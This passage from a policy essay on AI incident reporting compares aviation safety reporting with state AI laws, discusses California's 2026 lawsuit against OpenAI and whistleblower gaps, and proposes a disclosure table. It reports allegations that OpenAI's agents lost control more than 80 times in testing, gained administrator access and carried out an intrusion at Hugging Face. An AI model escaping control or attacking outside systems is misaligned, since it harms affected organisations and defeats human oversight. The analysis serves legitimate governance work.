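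Public reports also let customers protect themselves. A pharmacy that learns of a wrong dosing schedule can switch off its chatbot the same afternoon, but a confidential report helps the pharmacy only if an official passes the warning on.

In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach to an airport near Washington and nearly hit a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. AI developers have agreed to exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement and saw no public evidence that xAI shared such information with anyone.

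Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps its commitments only if those commitments are public. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Some information is useful to other experts but too sensitive to publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending reports of harm, near misses and dangerous capabilities to government, other developers and independent experts. Details of training and of upcoming models would go only to government. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part.

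This would probably have been enough to pass on a lesson like United's. But the proposal leaves out deployers and users, who may need a warning most urgently, and if a developer refused to take part, its customers would stay exposed to faults its rivals knew about. Kolt and colleagues also accept that the categories overlap. For example, a description of how a developer keeps its model under control may reveal how it built the model.

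### Why keep reports confidential?

Only some details of an incident could help attackers if made public. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish while it still works, but there is rarely any danger in publishing the date of the incident, the number of people harmed or whether the model is still running.

Trade secrets also justify removing some details, but not withholding a whole report. When developers redact documents that Illinois requires them to publish, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A legislature could apply the same rule to incident reports, which would discourage blanket redactions like those in Tesla's crash reports.

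Developers also worry that plaintiffs and prosecutors will use their reports against them. The most serious argument for secrecy is that people will admit less if an admission can hurt them. Supporters of this argument often cite aviation.

### What aviation keeps secret

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, began collecting voluntary safety reports in 1975. It handed the work to NASA the following year because it expected people to speak more freely to an agency that could not punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

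The volume of reports supports the argument that protecting people who report encourages candour. But the system keeps much less secret than the AI laws do. NASA puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database. The protection also covers only individuals, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics, and does not let an airline conceal a crash.

After a serious accident, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes a report that names the airline. Congress addressed the fear of lawsuits by barring the board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. CIRCIA, the unfinished law on cyberattacks, similarly bars courts from admitting a company's incident report as evidence, but it does not protect the underlying facts.

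The state AI laws do almost the opposite, keeping incident reports from the public but not from officials who can sue. In Illinois, the developer must send its report directly to the Attorney General. California's emergency office may pass reports to "appropriate state agencies", and SB 53 does not bar those agencies from using them. A developer therefore has much the same reason to be guarded as it would with a public report, while customers and researchers do not get to see what it filed.

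Aviation's practice of removing names from reports would be hard to copy exactly. It usually hides who sent a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but it would not hide which developer sent one when there are only a handful of frontier developers. A confidential system might work better for individual engineers who report near misses to a neutral body. Their employers could still often guess who wrote a report, so the body would need to combine several cases before publishing anything.

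### The investigations of 2026

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of obstructing the state's investigations and developing models without adequate safeguards (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

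The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's opening does not define a loss of control, so these cases could range from trivial lapses to serious escapes.

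Both sides of the argument about candour can cite this case. If the allegations are true, OpenAI gave little information to an office that could sue it, as supporters of confidentiality would predict. But OpenAI could have published a count of these events in the months after the intrusion, and the figure instead came out in the state's lawsuit. Confidentiality may improve the quality of a report, but nothing in this case suggests that it would have led OpenAI to report without a legal duty.

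The complaint also uses OpenAI's own statements against it, contrasting the company's assurances about strict controls with its later admission that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. An honest account of a failure is therefore risky mainly for a company that has already made reassuring claims. A cautious lawyer could advise companies to make fewer claims about safety, or to say less after an incident.

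The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By then, Anthropic had disclosed several of its own incidents. Other developers could conclude that openness invites investigation, unless regulators visibly treat companies that report promptly better than those that wait.

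### What whistleblowers add

An employee can tell the authorities about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects any employee from retaliation for telling the government that a developer broke the law, which includes failing to report a critical safety incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Employees responsible for incident risks can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their reports, and tell the board every quarter about the reports and the company's responses.

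The Institute for Law & AI finds several gaps in the law. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use both to test models. It also does not make clear which employees count as responsible for incident risks. A danger to 40 people would not qualify as catastrophic. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

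The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits whistleblower protection. Because California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, an employee who told the state about it could not have relied on the protection for exposing an unreported incident. To be protected, the employee would have needed to show a catastrophic danger, or a breach of another law or of OpenAI's published framework.

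The law also does not protect people who take their concerns to outside researchers. Duball, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Whatever they shared, SB 53 mainly protects disclosures to authorities and to responsible people inside the company, not to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood.

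Other places protect whistleblowers differently. New York's final law left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState, but the state's general employment law already protects contractors and covers reports of danger to even one person. Illinois's SB 315 adds protections for AI employees, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors.

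### Who should hear about each kind of failure?

The arguments above support treating different failures differently, and the table gives one workable way to divide them. Its deadlines draw on existing rules where they exist, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

| Failure | Regulator or other authority | Others who need to know | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen weights** | Within 24 hours, before any harm | Other developers, within days, if they face the same attack | The fact of the theft within weeks, unless police need a delay; never the method while it still works |
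| **Loss of control** | Within 24 hours if it continues or has reached outside systems; otherwise 72 hours | Affected organisations, immediately | A short notice once contained; a full account within 90 days |
| **Serious misuse** | Within 72 hours; immediately for weapons or a threat to life | Victims, and developers facing the same group | Tactics and totals in regular reports; no weapons details |
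| **Failed safeguards** | When the developer confirms a serious failure | Deployers and developers with the same weakness, immediately | Details after a fix; a general warning within 90 days if there is none |
| **Harmful updates** | Within 72 hours | Deployers, the same day | The same day, with the cause to follow |
| **Deaths linked to chatbots** | Within 10 days of a reasonable suspicion | Deployers, if the fault may recur | Regular counts with figures on use; individual cases only with care for privacy |
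| **Near misses in testing** | Every three months; sooner if severe | Other developers and independent experts | Yearly totals for each company, with anonymised lessons |

A theft of weights should be kept secret at first, because police may be watching the thief and an announcement could attract buyers. But the people whom an attacker might target with the stolen model also have an interest in knowing, and a company could use a police investigation as an excuse to say nothing for years. The authority should therefore decide whether to delay an announcement, and any delay should end after a fixed period unless the authority renews it.

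When a model escapes, the organisations it reaches need the facts first. A full public account also matters because outside researchers may find a weakness that other developers share. It matters even more when no outsider is affected, because then there is no outside victim to announce the attack, as Hugging Face did. California's complaint alleges such a case, in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Developers could object that attackers, or even later models trained on public text, would learn from a detailed account how to escape. But they could leave out the technical steps and still explain which controls failed and how long staff took to notice.

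Published reports of misuse can help banks, election officials and ordinary users recognise a scam. Reports on attempts to make weapons should go to specialised security agencies, which Kolt and colleagues suggest could be better recipients than a single AI regulator. A fair objection to companies' existing reports is that they cover only the misuse a company caught. Including how long each campaign ran before detection would make the reports more useful, though less flattering to the companies.

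Software companies usually disclose a flaw once a fix is available. This is a good starting point for failed safeguards, although some weaknesses in models have no reliable fix. Security researchers often argue that attackers will rediscover a flaw anyway, so secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. Developers answer that anyone can copy a prompt that defeats a safeguard. A general warning that leaves out the prompt addresses much of both concerns, because it still lets deployers restrict what their agents may do.

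The case for immediate public notice is strongest for harmful updates. An attacker can do almost nothing with the knowledge that a new version confuses two dosing schedules, while customers can act on it at once. The main objection is that a hasty notice could frighten patients into stopping a drug they need. The developer can reduce that risk by naming the drug, the wrong advice and the affected dates, and by telling patients to check with a pharmacist.

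It is harder to decide whether to make deaths public, because reports may contain a person's most private conversations and detailed publicity about a suicide can lead to imitation. Bereaved families may still want publication, because each case looks isolated until somebody counts them. Developers will object that a count implies blame even where nobody has proved that the product caused the death. The count would also need to be set against usage figures, as with car crashes, to be fair to the most popular products.

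Confidentiality is easiest to defend for near misses, because they harmed nobody, they are numerous, and the regulator depends on staff to notice and describe them. But secret summaries can hide a common fault, as they did with surgical staplers. Publishing each company's total would limit that danger. The totals could also penalise the developer that looks hardest for problems, so they should come with some measure of how much testing each developer did.

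### When the danger is a user

A developer may have the only warning that a particular person is dangerous, even if its model refused every dangerous request. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but had not seen a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Gomez and colleagues' criteria excluded this case, and none of the laws on AI incidents clearly required a report.

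In this case the report should go to the police, because an AI regulator cannot visit a suspect's home and publishing the person's name would be indefensible. American law lets a company disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life, but generally does not require it to. One exception is child sexual abuse material, which companies must report to a national clearing house. That duty is workable partly because it covers material a company has already found, whereas reporting a future attack depends on a prediction.

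The closest precedent for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff*, in which California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, whereas a chatbot company sees text from hundreds of millions of strangers, many of whom are writing fiction, venting anger or asking for help.

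Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms. Suppose 800 of 800 million users are planning an attack. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would produce 720 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones. If human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, the police would receive about 650 correct warnings and 800 mistaken ones. Some people would accept that ratio to prevent a massacre, but others would object that armed officers would turn up at innocent people's doors and that distressed users would stop confiding in a chatbot if they feared a visit.

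A narrow duty seems easier to justify than a broad one. It could apply when trained staff, not only a classifier, find a credible threat of serious violence against a person or place. Requiring the threat to be imminent may exclude too many cases, since the shooting came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account. The developer should also have to record its reasons when it considers a referral and decides against it. A regulator could inspect a sample of those decisions and publish the number of cases each company reviewed and referred, but nothing about the users.
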